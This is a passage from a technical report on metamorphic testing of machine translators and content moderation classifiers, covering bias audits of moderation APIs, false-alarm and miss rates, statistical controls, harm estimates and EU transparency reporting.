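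| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | 0.12 |

None of these sentences should be flagged. A filter using these scores would allow all of them at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.4 it would block "Being Muslim is fun" and allow "Being Christian is fun".

The full test used 25,738 pairs made from short templates and 9,190 made from real posts in HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts. The main results by group were:

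- Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most consistently, in every service and both sets of text. The average gap was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the label "LGBTQ+".
- Words for Muslims and Jews raised Amazon's scores on harmless text more than any other group's words raised any service's scores. On hateful text this effect disappeared.
- Words for women and Black people had small negative gaps.
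- Asian people had little negative bias, and words for Latinos usually scored lower than their White counterparts.
- The auditors could not draw a conclusion about disabled people. The templates contained no suitable sentences, and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs.

OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall. The gaps were generally larger for harmless text than for hateful text, probably because a hateful sentence already scores close to the maximum, so naming a group can't raise its score much.

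A positive gap can still harm the group, because a service that scores texts about Latinos lower may also miss more of the hatred directed at them. The auditors suspect the training data contained too few examples of such hatred.

### Misses and wrongful flags in the same audit

Substitution shows whether a service treats groups differently, but not how often it is wrong. Hartmann and colleagues measured errors separately on four labelled datasets. Civil Comments consists of fairly long reader comments, many openly abusive. ToxiGen is partly machine-written and focuses on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs. One of its statements ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming any group.

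The table gives the percentage of hateful texts that each service missed and the percentage of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen: misses | ToxiGen: wrongful flags | Civil Comments: misses | Civil Comments: wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Google | 35.5 | 39.1 | 1.8 | 58.4 |
| Microsoft | 63.9 | 16.4 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| OpenAI | – | – | 25.6 | 17.1 |
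| Perspective | 75.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 | 3.3 |

OpenAI's ToxiGen figures are missing because the published ones contradict each other. Half of the texts were hateful, so the published rates of misses and wrongful flags imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%.

Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and 20.9% of those in Civil Comments. Part of the difference may come from familiarity, since Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, also published Civil Comments. Part of it comes from the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 82.9% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate but raised the rate of wrongful flags above 1.2%. ToxiGen's texts are machine-written, but Perspective also missed 55% of the hateful texts in SBIC, a collection of real posts with a lot of implicit hate.

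Robustness tests like MTTM's are unlikely to reveal these misses, because they start from texts the service already flags, and implicit hate often contains no obviously hateful words to disguise.

To find the cause of the errors, the auditors estimated how much each word contributed to the score. Group names such as "gay" and "Muslim" made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, while positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" made hateful texts more likely to be approved. The auditors also read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of the wrongful flags from Microsoft and 6% of those from Perspective, and counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% for every service.

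Google's results show that a substitution test can miss a serious problem. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The auditors expected the substitution test to show a similarly strong bias against Muslims, but it did not, and they call for more research into the disagreement. This may be because Google's service also scores texts for topics, including "religion and belief" and "health". If the auditors' settings counted those scores, a harmless text about Judaism or disability could be flagged for its topic. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would then make little difference, because both texts are about religion.

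The audit ran from March to August 2024, and the services may have changed since. A later paper, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), describes how Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users a version number to record. When other researchers rescored one set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Testers should therefore submit both members of a pair at about the same time, because an update between the two queries could look like a violation.

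### When the right verdict depends on the group

Changing the group named in a sentence should sometimes change the verdict, although group substitution tests assume it shouldn't. "Women belong in the kitchen" is a familiar sexist remark, while "Men belong in the kitchen" sounds more like a joke about sharing the cooking. The correct verdict also depends on the moderation policy. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists aren't a protected group, but the same sentence about Muslims is hate speech. A filter that treats such pairs differently may be working as its operator intended.

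The auditors accept that the method works only if both versions have comparable connotations and the rest of the sentence doesn't interact with the group's name. They therefore used mostly short, explicit sentences that avoid stereotypes, and reported harmless and hateful texts separately because the assumption is more likely to hold for harmless ones.

This answer is good for the templates, since it is hard to think of a policy that would allow "Being straight is great" and forbid "Being gay is great". It is weaker for the real posts. In one of them, a complaint that the Muslim world was cheating Christians became one that the Christian world was cheating Christians, which hardly makes sense. The word list also pairs "Arabic" with "Christian", although one usually describes a language and the other a religion. Of the 4,140 HateXplain pairs about Muslims, 97% were hateful, which leaves only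 about 120 harmless ones.

Before running the filter in their own tests, moderation teams can have someone read both versions and judge whether they should get the same verdict under the site's policy. If they should, the pair belongs under an invariance relation. If they should clearly get different verdicts, the pair belongs under a difference relation. If the reader can't decide, the team should leave the pair out.

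### A small test set with both kinds of relation

A single altered sentence can test both relations in a translator. If the source input is "The team ordered 1,500 eggs" and the follow-up input is "The team ordered 15,000 eggs", the number in the translation must change and everything else should stay the same. Replacing "ordered" with "cancelled" tests the verb in the same way, though in some languages the words around it may have to change too.

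Suppose the source input to a moderation filter is "I hate immigrants", and a person has confirmed that the site's policy forbids it. The table shows how two bad filters would handle six follow-up inputs. One flags any text that contains the word "hate", and the other flags any text that names a social group. Both correctly flag the source input.

| Follow-up input | Label should be | Filter for "hate" | Filter for group names |
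|---|---|---|---|
| "I h4te immigrants." | The same | Violation | Holds |
| "I hate Muslims." | The same | Holds | Holds |
| "I love immigrants." | Different | Holds | Violation |
| "Nobody should hate immigrants." | Different | Violation | Violation |
| "It hurts when people say 'I hate immigrants'." | Different | Violation | Violation |
| "I hate cauliflower." | Different | Violation | Holds |

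The difference relations show that the filter for group names flags praise and counter-speech as readily as abuse, although it would look perfect if we had only the first two rows.

A second source input, "My neighbours are immigrants", tests harmless text. Changing "immigrants" to "Muslims" should leave the label the same, and both filters satisfy that relation. But the filter for group names satisfies it by wrongly flagging both sentences, so the tester should also check each label against the policy. A person only has to label the source, because the relation then gives the right label for every follow-up. The tester can then count misses and wrongful flags as well as violations. Each kind of edit should be reported separately, since a hundred easy spelling changes could otherwise hide a complete failure on negation.

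## How many reported failures are real, and how many errors are missed

The number of violations is a poor estimate of the number of errors, because it includes false alarms and leaves out errors that satisfy the relation. Measuring either problem requires reading the outputs or comparing them with known answers. Cho and colleagues did both in 2025, in what they call the most comprehensive study of metamorphic testing on language models.

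### Half a million tests of three language models

The researchers collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. Of these, 24 relations are for translation and 11 for content moderation. They built 36 of the 191 into their tool, LLMORPH, mostly choosing relations that suit several tasks, and ran them on four:

- answering a question about a passage
- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another
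- sentiment analysis
- relation extraction, which means naming the connection between two people or things in a text

None of these is translation or moderation, so the results don't show how often translators or filters fail. The models are also old, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The study's method of checking its reported failures is still useful.

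For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 source inputs from a labelled dataset. They used ordinary code for simple edits, such as typing mistakes, and Hermes 2 for harder ones, such as paraphrases, although Hermes 2 was also one of the systems under test. The paper reports 561,267 tests, but its tables add up to 549,548.

The outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The models sometimes answered heavily garbled questions suspiciously well, probably because they had seen the datasets in training, so these rates may be too low.

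The differences between relations were much larger, with failure rates from 0% to 80%. One of the relations near 0% requires that the model not call two statements contradictory if a text implies both. This rules out only one of three possible answers, and the models almost never gave that answer, even though 27% of their source answers in the same tests were wrong. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two names. The model should then reverse the relationship, so that if Ann is Ben's mother, Ben is Ann's son, but it usually didn't.

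Zheng and colleagues describe a tension between weak relations, which miss failures, and strong ones, which produce false alarms. A tester could change the 18% average substantially just by choosing different relations, so it depends on the relations as well as the models.

### Reading 967 violations

Three of the researchers divided up a sample of 967 violations and judged whether each was a real failure. (The paper's introduction says 937.) They found that 62% were real. The false alarms fell into three main classes:

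| Class | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad alteration | The edit changed the input too much or too little. | A misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. |
| Bad comparison of outputs | The program misjudged whether two answers agreed. | It treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I. |
| Senseless relation | The relation made no sense for that input. | The readers found only one case. |

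Bad alterations were the most common class, and the checks described earlier are meant to remove them.

How often bad comparisons caused false alarms depended on the task. For free-text answers, the program measured similarity with a small BERT model and treated two answers as equivalent above a score of 0.8. It often treated "unknown" and a longer statement with the same meaning as different, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. Natural language inference had no such problem because the model picks one of three labels, which a program can compare exactly. Exact comparison also works for moderation systems that return labels, but not for translation.

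Cho and colleagues took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, however many it had produced, to stop a few relations from dominating the sample. The 62% is therefore not the share of all violations that were real. Suppose one relation yields 9,000 violations, 40% of them real, and another yields 1,000, 84% of them real. Equal samples from each would average 62% real, but only 44% of all 10,000 violations would be real. A tester can estimate the overall share by weighting each relation's result by its number of violations.

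Three violations are also too few to judge any single combination. Even if all three are real, the 95% confidence interval for the share of that combination's violations that are real runs from 29% to 100%.

### False alarms in tests of translators

Cho and colleagues argue that language models don't make false alarms much worse. For comparison, they list the lowest and highest false-alarm rates from earlier papers, including eight on translation:

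| Way of testing translation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0% | 22% |
| TransRepair | 9% | 23% |
| Structure-invariant testing | 22% | 30% |
| Back-translation | 22% | 30% |
| CIT | 13% | 37% |
| Syntactic tree pruning | 16% | 38% |
| Word closures | 30% | 43% |
| Pathological invariance | 23% | 57% |

Their own 38% is within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any result would be.

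The papers also use different rules for what counts as a real failure. Structure-invariant testing has a false-alarm rate of 22% to 30% because its inventors counted any translation error in the reported sentences as a real failure. The same method had a false-alarm rate of 61% for Google under Xie and colleagues' stricter rule and on different sentences. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without the rule that the readers applied.

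### Checking the relations against known answers

Because the source inputs came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was correct. That gives four possible outcomes, with these approximate shares of all tests:

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The source answer was wrong in 37% of tests. The relation flagged the error in 10% of tests and missed it in 27%, so it missed nearly three in four wrong source answers. Cho and colleagues suggest this happens because a model that gets the source input wrong will often get the follow-up input wrong in the same way.

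A violation is only a weak sign that the source answer is wrong. The source answer was wrong in 48% of tests with a violation (10 of 21) and 34% of tests that passed (27 of 80).

The results by task suggest that the overall figures are, if anything, too kind to the method:

| Task | Violation rate | Source answer wrong | Share of wrong source answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 24% | 13% |
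| Natural language inference | 17% | 29% | 21% |
| Sentiment analysis | 25% | 18% | 28% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | 34% |

The 87% error rate for relation extraction is surely too high. Two people can be connected in several ways, but the researchers picked one of the listed connections at random as the right answer, so other valid answers counted as wrong. Excluding that task, the metamorphic relations missed about 82% of the wrong answers to the source inputs.

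The comparison of outputs may miss some errors. The researchers set its similarity thresholds to keep 75% of the true positives in preliminary data. If "true positives" means real failures here, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the comparison discarded a quarter of them in that data.

The 11% of tests with a correct source answer and a violation are the best argument for the method, because labels on the source inputs can't reveal these failures. *LLMORPH* gives an example from GPT-4o. In the passage, the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question is which geological features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown" to the original, but when the program added some spaces, it answered "cirque". The second answer was wrong, even though glaciers do carve cirques, because the prompt allowed only information from the passage. A person inspecting the violation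 therefore has to know the prompt.

The paper's introduction describes these cases as 11% of the failures that traditional testing misses, but they are 11% of all tests, and some are false alarms. If 62% of them were real, the real ones would make up about 7% of all tests. A tester who already has labels could also find many of these cases without a metamorphic relation. When an edit shouldn't change the answer, the tester can check the follow-up answer against the original label.

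For translation, the best evidence on missed errors comes from Xie and colleagues, because two people labelled every pair, including those the programs had passed. On Google's English-to-Chinese translations, structure-invariant testing caught 48.5% of the real violations, CIT 58.6%, CAT 61.8% and Purity 81.1%. These figures measure something easier than those of Cho and colleagues, which look much worse. A pair counts as a violation only if the translator was inconsistent, so a word mistranslated the same way in both sentences doesn't count as a miss.

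### Rerunning the unaltered inputs

In the control run suggested earlier for translators, the tester submits the unaltered source inputs a second time. This shows how many violations are unrelated to the perturbation.

Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, tested models that look for bad practices in the files that automate software projects. They made edits that shouldn't change the models' answers, such as adding a neutral comment or changing the indentation, and ran the unedited files three times as a control. Each model made 1,710 yes-or-no decisions.

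| Model | Decisions changed on a plain rerun | Decisions changed after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Decisions | 0 | 54 |
| Tev1 4B | 0 | 61 |
| Jev 1.13 | 32.7 on average | 47 on average |

Measured against the control, the edits account for only about 14 of Jev's 47 changes, or 0.8% of its decisions. Without the control, Jev would look nearly as sensitive to the edits as GPT Decisions. GPT Decisions always gave the same file the same scores, but adding one neutral comment raised a score from 0.03 to 0.76.

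The timing of the control also matters. Gheyi and colleagues ran GPT Decisions on the edited files about 26 hours after the last control run, so they can't rule out that the provider updated the model in between. A tester can avoid this doubt by mixing control and altered inputs in one batch.

Their results also confirm that violations reveal few errors. GPT Decisions was wrong on 419 of the unaltered cases, and the edits corrected only 30 of those answers, so 93% of the errors produced no violation. The edits also made 24 correct answers wrong, which nearly offset the corrections and left the model's overall score almost unchanged.

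A control is more important for translators than for moderation filters because text varies more than labels do. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), restarting one language model and sending it the same requests changed 24.56% of the generated texts, but only 1.38% of the grades that a program gave them. Sending the requests in a different order raised these figures to 29.00% and 1.72%. The texts were identical when a setting stopped other requests in the same batch from affecting the calculation, but few people who test a commercial service can choose that setting.

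*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that between 0.7% and 2.7% of test items changed at least once on three model services, even at temperature 0, which is meant to make the model always choose the most probable token. Perturbing the inputs had a larger effect.

For moderation, *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes a second kind of control, which adds 64 random characters to the model's instructions along with a note to ignore them. A changed verdict after a paraphrase may be right, because the wording of a policy or prompt can legitimately decide a case, but a change caused by a random string has no such justification.

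### Repeating tests when the output varies

Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28% failed all ten runs, 62% failed at least six, and 8% never failed again. They conclude that the failures are reliable and that random variation is not a major concern.

That conclusion is generous, because by their figures, tests that failed once failed again on only about 61% of reruns. If the overall failure rate stays at 18%, about 7% of all tests would go from fail to pass on a second run, and about as many would go from pass to fail. The researchers didn't rerun the tests that had passed, so they didn't measure this second group directly. A single run could give a fair estimate of the average failure rate even if the list of failures changed considerably from run to run.

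A failure that recurs isn't necessarily real. In the sample that the researchers had read, 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms occurred in all ten runs. The share was 46% for false alarms caused by bad alterations, because the question is garbled in every run, and zero for those about "unknown" answers. Repeating the test helps remove false alarms caused by varying outputs, but a person still has to check the alterations.

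When outputs vary, it is better to compare how often each answer occurs than to compare two single answers. Suppose a moderation filter flags a post with probability p and the altered post with probability q. The chance that one run of each gives different labels is:

chance of a violation = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If p and q are both 0.5, half of all single-run tests will report a violation even though the alteration made no difference. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, the alteration has a large effect, but the chance of a violation is only slightly higher, at 58%. Running each version ten times would usually separate the two cases.

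Even ten runs of each post can be too few to show whether the filter treats them differently. If it flags the original nine times and the altered post four times, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A tester who wants an overall failure rate will normally learn more from testing another source input than from running the same one an eleventh time.

For longer outputs such as translations, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes how to compare two sets of outputs using embeddings. The method gives a p-value and an effect size, which measures how much the two sets differ. Testers need the effect size because, with enough runs, even a trivial change in wording will produce a small p-value.

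Where labels exist, repeated runs can also show whether a type of alteration makes the task easier or harder. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) collected 30 answers to the original and 30 to the altered version of each statistics question from 26 models. The differences in the number of correct answers between the two versions centred on zero, so the alterations probably did not make the questions easier or harder in general, though they could still have spoiled individual questions.

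Zheng and colleagues recommend recording the model version, settings and prompt with every run, because a commercial provider may change the system without announcing it.

### Inspecting violations and passes

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 source posts and one altered version of each through a moderation filter. There are 120 violations and 880 passes. People then read a random sample of each and decide whether the filter gave at least one wrong verdict in the pair. These invented figures show how to estimate the totals:

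| | Pairs | Inspected | Pairs with an error | Estimated total with an error | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 120 | 60 | 39 | 78 | 63 to 91 |
| Passes | 880 | 200 | 10 | 44 | 24 to 79 |

About 65% of the violations are real, and the test caught about 64% of the pairs with an error (78 out of an estimated 122). If the number of missed errors is between 24 and 79, the test caught between 50% and 76% of these pairs. The count of 120 violations is close to the estimated 122 errors only because the false alarms and missed errors happen to balance.

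Estimating the share of reported violations that are real requires a random sample. Many tools rank violations by how much the outputs differ, so the top of the list will contain a higher share of real failures than the list as a whole.

A tester who reads about 100 randomly chosen violations can estimate the share that are real to within 10 percentage points. Halving that margin takes nearly 400. Checking passed tests for missed errors takes a larger sample when errors are rare. If 1% of passed tests contain a missed error, a tester must read about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

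At least two people should judge each case without seeing the other's answer, and researchers should report how well they agreed. Xie and colleagues' two annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83. Chen and Besenk recruited raters online to judge whether altered texts were fluent and had kept their labels. Agreement among these raters was 0.50, even after the researchers discarded 8 of 92 submissions for failing an attention check. When agreement is that low, disagreement between raters may matter more than sampling error.

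*From Untestable to Testable* recommends rerunning the same tests whenever the model or prompt changes and tracking the failure rate. The tester should count how many tests changed in each direction. Suppose violations rise from 180 to 200 in 1,000 independent tests. If 30 tests went from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.002). If 120 went from pass to fail and 100 from fail to pass, it would do so about one time in five.

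### When 300 tests find no failures

A clean result needs an interval too. If the true violation rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If 300 tests produce no violations, the violation rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n when n trials produce no events. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the limit for 300 tests rises to 1.5%.

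Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, and they apply it separately to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule also applies separately to each metamorphic relation. If the 300 tests consist of 30 for each of ten relations, finding no violations only limits each relation's violation rate to about 10%.

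A program that makes ten altered versions of each of 30 posts produces 300 tests, but these are not independent, because versions of the same post tend to pass or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 30 independent tests, and the limit would again be about 10%.

The limit applies to the violation rate, and the error rate may be higher. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a relation catches only a quarter of the errors, a violation rate of up to 1% could mean an error rate of up to 4%. A relation that catches no errors would give 300 clean results however many errors the system made.

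Finally, the calculation covers only inputs like those in the test. If the 300 source inputs were a random sample of English news sentences and the tester swapped one noun in each, the 1% limit applies to noun swaps in English news sentences. Testing more news sentences would not extend the limit to text messages, Arabic or misspelled words.

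## What test results say about the safety of a system in use

People choosing a machine translation system or a moderation filter want to know how often it will fail their own users, and how badly. A metamorphic test, such as one that swaps nouns in news sentences, can provide part of the answer. The rest depends on things the test doesn't measure, such as how many people disguise their posts or whether anyone checks a translation before acting on it.

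### What a test can establish

A single confirmed violation proves that a failure exists, however well the system does on other inputs. That is enough to file a bug report or refute a vendor's claim that disguised insults never get through, but it doesn't show how common the failure is.

Running the same tests on two versions of a system can also show that the new version does worse than the last. This is probably the most useful everyday result, because any bias in the choice of tests affects both versions. An apparent improvement is less reliable if the new version was trained on the old one's failures, so some tests should stay hidden from the developers.

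A fair comparison of two systems' stability uses only inputs that both handled correctly before the alteration. Suppose filter A flags 900 of 1,000 abusive posts, and filter B flags only the 300 most blatant. When the tester disguises the posts that each filter flagged, A misses 270 of its 900 (30%) and B misses 60 of its 300 (20%). B has the lower miss rate, but its posts were easier to catch. If A misses only 30 of the 300 posts that both filters had flagged, A is the more stable filter on those posts. It also catches 630 disguised posts in total, compared with B's 240.

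### What a test can't establish alone

An error finding rate doesn't measure how often a system fails in real use, because the tester picks the posts and disguises every one. In the MTTM sample, the writers had disguised only about 8% of the toxic messages. To estimate the failure rate on a particular site, someone has to label a random sample of its posts.

A clean result doesn't prove the absence of failures either, since it limits only the rate of violations, and only on similar inputs.

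Testing with a fixed list of disguises also can't show how well a filter will catch insults from people who adapt. Someone who posts an insult can see whether it appears and, if it doesn't, change another letter. Górski and colleagues' closed-loop test of their normaliser has the same limit. To measure resistance to adaptive attacks, a tester needs people or attack programs that can see each response and try again, and the report should say how many attempts they had.

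The number of violations doesn't measure harm, because a rude joke that three people saw counts the same as a threat that thousands saw. The harm from wrongful flags varies as much, since a filter may hide a film review or a request for help in an emergency.

### From an error finding rate to misses per million posts

A worked example shows how much these missing facts matter. Suppose a site receives a million posts, counting each one once however often its writer resubmits it. The site's filter performs as Google's did in MTTM's abuse test: it flags 80% of abusive posts without a disguise, and its error finding rate, averaged over the kinds of disguise, is about 50%. Everything else is an assumption:

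- 1% of the posts, or 10,000, are harmful.
- Writers disguise 8% of the harmful posts, as in the MTTM sample.
- If the filter blocks a disguised post, the writer may try again with a new disguise, which has the same chance of working.
- A post that would pass without a disguise also passes with one.
- Human reviewers remove some share of the posts that the filter misses.

With one attempt and no human review, the filter misses 20% of the 9,200 undisguised posts, which is 1,840. It misses 60% of the 800 disguised ones: the 20% that would have passed anyway, and half of the other 80%. That adds 480, for a total of 2,320 misses per million posts. The general formula is:

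misses = H × [(1 − k) + d × k × (1 − (1 − e)ʳ)] × (1 − v)

H is the number of harmful posts, k is the share that the filter flags when undisguised, d is the share that writers disguise, e is the error finding rate, r is the number of attempts, and v is the share of misses that reviewers remove. The next table varies d, r and v and keeps the test result, e, the same.

| Harmful posts disguised | Attempts | Misses removed by reviewers | Misses left per million posts |
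|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 2,000 |
| 8% | 1 | 0% | 2,320 |
| 8% | 3 | 0% | 2,560 |
| 8% | 1 | 50% | 1,160 |
| 40% | 1 | 0% | 3,600 |
| 40% | 3 | 0% | 4,800 |
| 40% | 3 | 50% | 2,400 |
| 100% | 3 | 0% | 9,000 |

The same error finding rate of 50% can mean anywhere from 1,160 to 9,000 misses, depending on what writers and reviewers do. In the 8% case, disguises cause only 320 of the 2,320 misses. Halving the error finding rate would prevent 160 misses, while raising the share of plain abuse that the filter flags from 80% to 85% would prevent 480. A developer who looked only at the robustness test would probably choose the less effective improvement.

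The priorities change if people adapt. In the last row, everyone who wants to post abuse disguises it and tries up to three times, and nine in ten of them succeed. The assumption about retries is crude, because the test doesn't account for the possibility that a writer may learn which disguises work or that a site may suspend an account after the second attempt.

False alarms have a small effect on the total. If a third of the violations were false alarms, the error finding rate would fall to about 33%, and the total in the 8% case would fall from 2,320 to about 2,213. Doubling the share of posts that are harmful would double every number in the table.

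The error finding rate can't be used to estimate wrongful flags. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless reader comments in one benchmark. At that rate, the filter would wrongly flag about 32,700 of the site's 990,000 harmless posts. In the 8% case it would correctly flag 7,680 harmful posts, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. A site would have to measure its own rate of wrongful flags.

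### How a site uses the score

Commercial moderation services mostly return scores, and the customer decides what to do with them. In their audit of five services, Hartmann and colleagues describe sites that show every score to a human moderator, sites that send a moderator only the posts that score near the threshold, and small sites with few resources that may remove posts automatically. Instead of deleting a post, a site can hold it back temporarily, attach a warning, restrict it by age or stop recommending it.

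The same violation can therefore be a miss on one site and not on another. In the first section's example, the threshold was 0.7 and "You are an id1ot" scored 0.55. A site that ignores everything below 0.7 would publish the insult, but one that sends posts scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 to a moderator would probably catch it. If the disguise had lowered the score to 0.1, both sites would have published the post, so a test report should include the scores as well as the labels.

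Human review isn't an independent safeguard when the moderator can see the score. Hartmann and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. Jigsaw advises customers against full automation. Google told customers of its service that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", so customers had to assess the scores' reliability themselves.

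Other rules around the classifier can prevent failures or create them. A list of banned words may catch disguised abuse that the model misses. Hartmann and colleagues report in their later paper on Perspective's closure that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A writer could get abuse past the filter unaltered by putting it after a long harmless introduction, and a tester who submits only short messages won't discover this.

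User reports help, but they come after someone has seen the post, and members of a private group may never report abuse they enjoy. A site therefore needs to measure its own figure in place of the 50% in the worked example. It can hide some known harmful posts among those its moderators review to see how many they catch, and separately check how many of the harmful posts missed by the filter reach a moderator.

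### When a translation error matters

Often nothing else checks a machine translation system's output before it reaches the reader, so the reader is the main safeguard. Readers will usually notice that something is wrong with "Holmes' blood becomes bad", but the Korean supplier who received an order for 15,000 eggs had no reason to question it, because the sentence was clear. Each counts as one error in a test report, even though the fluent one is more dangerous.

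The harm from a translation error depends on how the translation is used. An error in a menu usually does a tourist little harm, but a patient who reads "take" where the doctor wrote "stop taking" may become seriously ill before anyone notices.

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2019), Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of instructions that doctors had written for patients going home. The translations were accurate for 92% of sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. The researchers judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

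About a quarter of the faulty Spanish sentences and two-fifths of the faulty Chinese ones were potentially harmful. Because this share differed between languages, even for the same documents and translator, a tester can't estimate harm by multiplying the number of errors by a constant. The risk also grows with the length of the document. If each sentence has an independent 8% chance of a harmful error, a six-sentence sheet has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

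These figures describe an older version of Google Translate, and a potentially harmful error may not injure a patient, who might ask a nurse or a bilingual relative about it. The study is still a good model for testers because the researchers used real instructions and rated the consequences of each error. A hospital could add difference relations for the most important details, for example by changing 5 mg to 50 mg or deleting "not", and have bilingual staff judge whether a patient would notice each confirmed error.

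### A result that expires

A test result can go out of date when the provider changes the system, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues report that the rescoring mentioned earlier, which labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic, also changed the order of 37 language models on a benchmark that used Perspective for scoring, so a model's rank could change even if its output stayed the same.

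The tests of Perspective described in earlier sections took place between 2020 and 2024, so they may have covered several different models under one name. But a test result doesn't become invalid after a set time. Hartmann and colleagues repeated the main parts of their audit after about three months and found consistent results.

Nobody will be able to repeat these tests after Perspective closes at the end of 2026. In its closure notice, Jigsaw cites reduced demand for a standalone tool as one reason and says it won't directly help users move to another service.

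To preserve some evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They recommend using the scores only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons. The archive is also of limited use for metamorphic testing, because a tester needs to submit new follow-up inputs. For example, even if the archive contains the score for an insult, it can't provide one for a disguised version that nobody submitted in time.

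A site that moves from Perspective to another service has to test again and choose a new threshold, because the same score may mean something different on the new service. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores using a collection in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of posts with that score on a real site would be toxic.

The replacement can change too. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always refers to the latest version. They recommend open models with clear version numbers, which a tester can keep and rerun. Customers of a closed service can save every input and output, along with the query date and threshold. They can also resubmit a small fixed set of texts every week and repeat the full test if the scores on that set change.

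### What European law asks platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires online services to publish reports on their moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, these must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Most small companies are exempt. The largest platforms must report every six months and break the indicators down by official EU language. The duty covers only moderation, so platforms don't have to report translation errors like the mistranslated "good morning" in the first section.

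The Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected that its usual meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't suit problems where one category is rare. If 1% of posts are harmful, a filter that allows everything is 99% accurate. They also objected that the Act leaves open which texts a company should use and who decides the correct labels.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a standard template in which providers must now report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system and describe how they calculated them. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches.

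The largest platforms' first reports on this template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives the figures for eight of these platforms. The table shows four of the eight, in per cent.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 |
| Instagram | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
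| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92 | 86.35 | 0.15 |

By Facebook's own figures, its automated moderation missed 48% of the rule-breaking content, yet its accuracy rounded to 100%. If YouTube's three figures all describe the same content, about 1.08% of that content broke the rules, and a system that flagged nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.92%. This calculation is rough because YouTube gave ranges instead of averages in its data on automated moderation. YouTube's recall is also so low that the company may have measured something different from what the others measured.

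The template may be part of the problem. Platforms use it to report recall "for automatically removed content", but they can't calculate recall from removed content alone, because the violations the system missed are still online. They also have to label a random sample of the posts they left up. If 1% of those posts break the rules, reviewers must read about 10,000 to find 100 violations.

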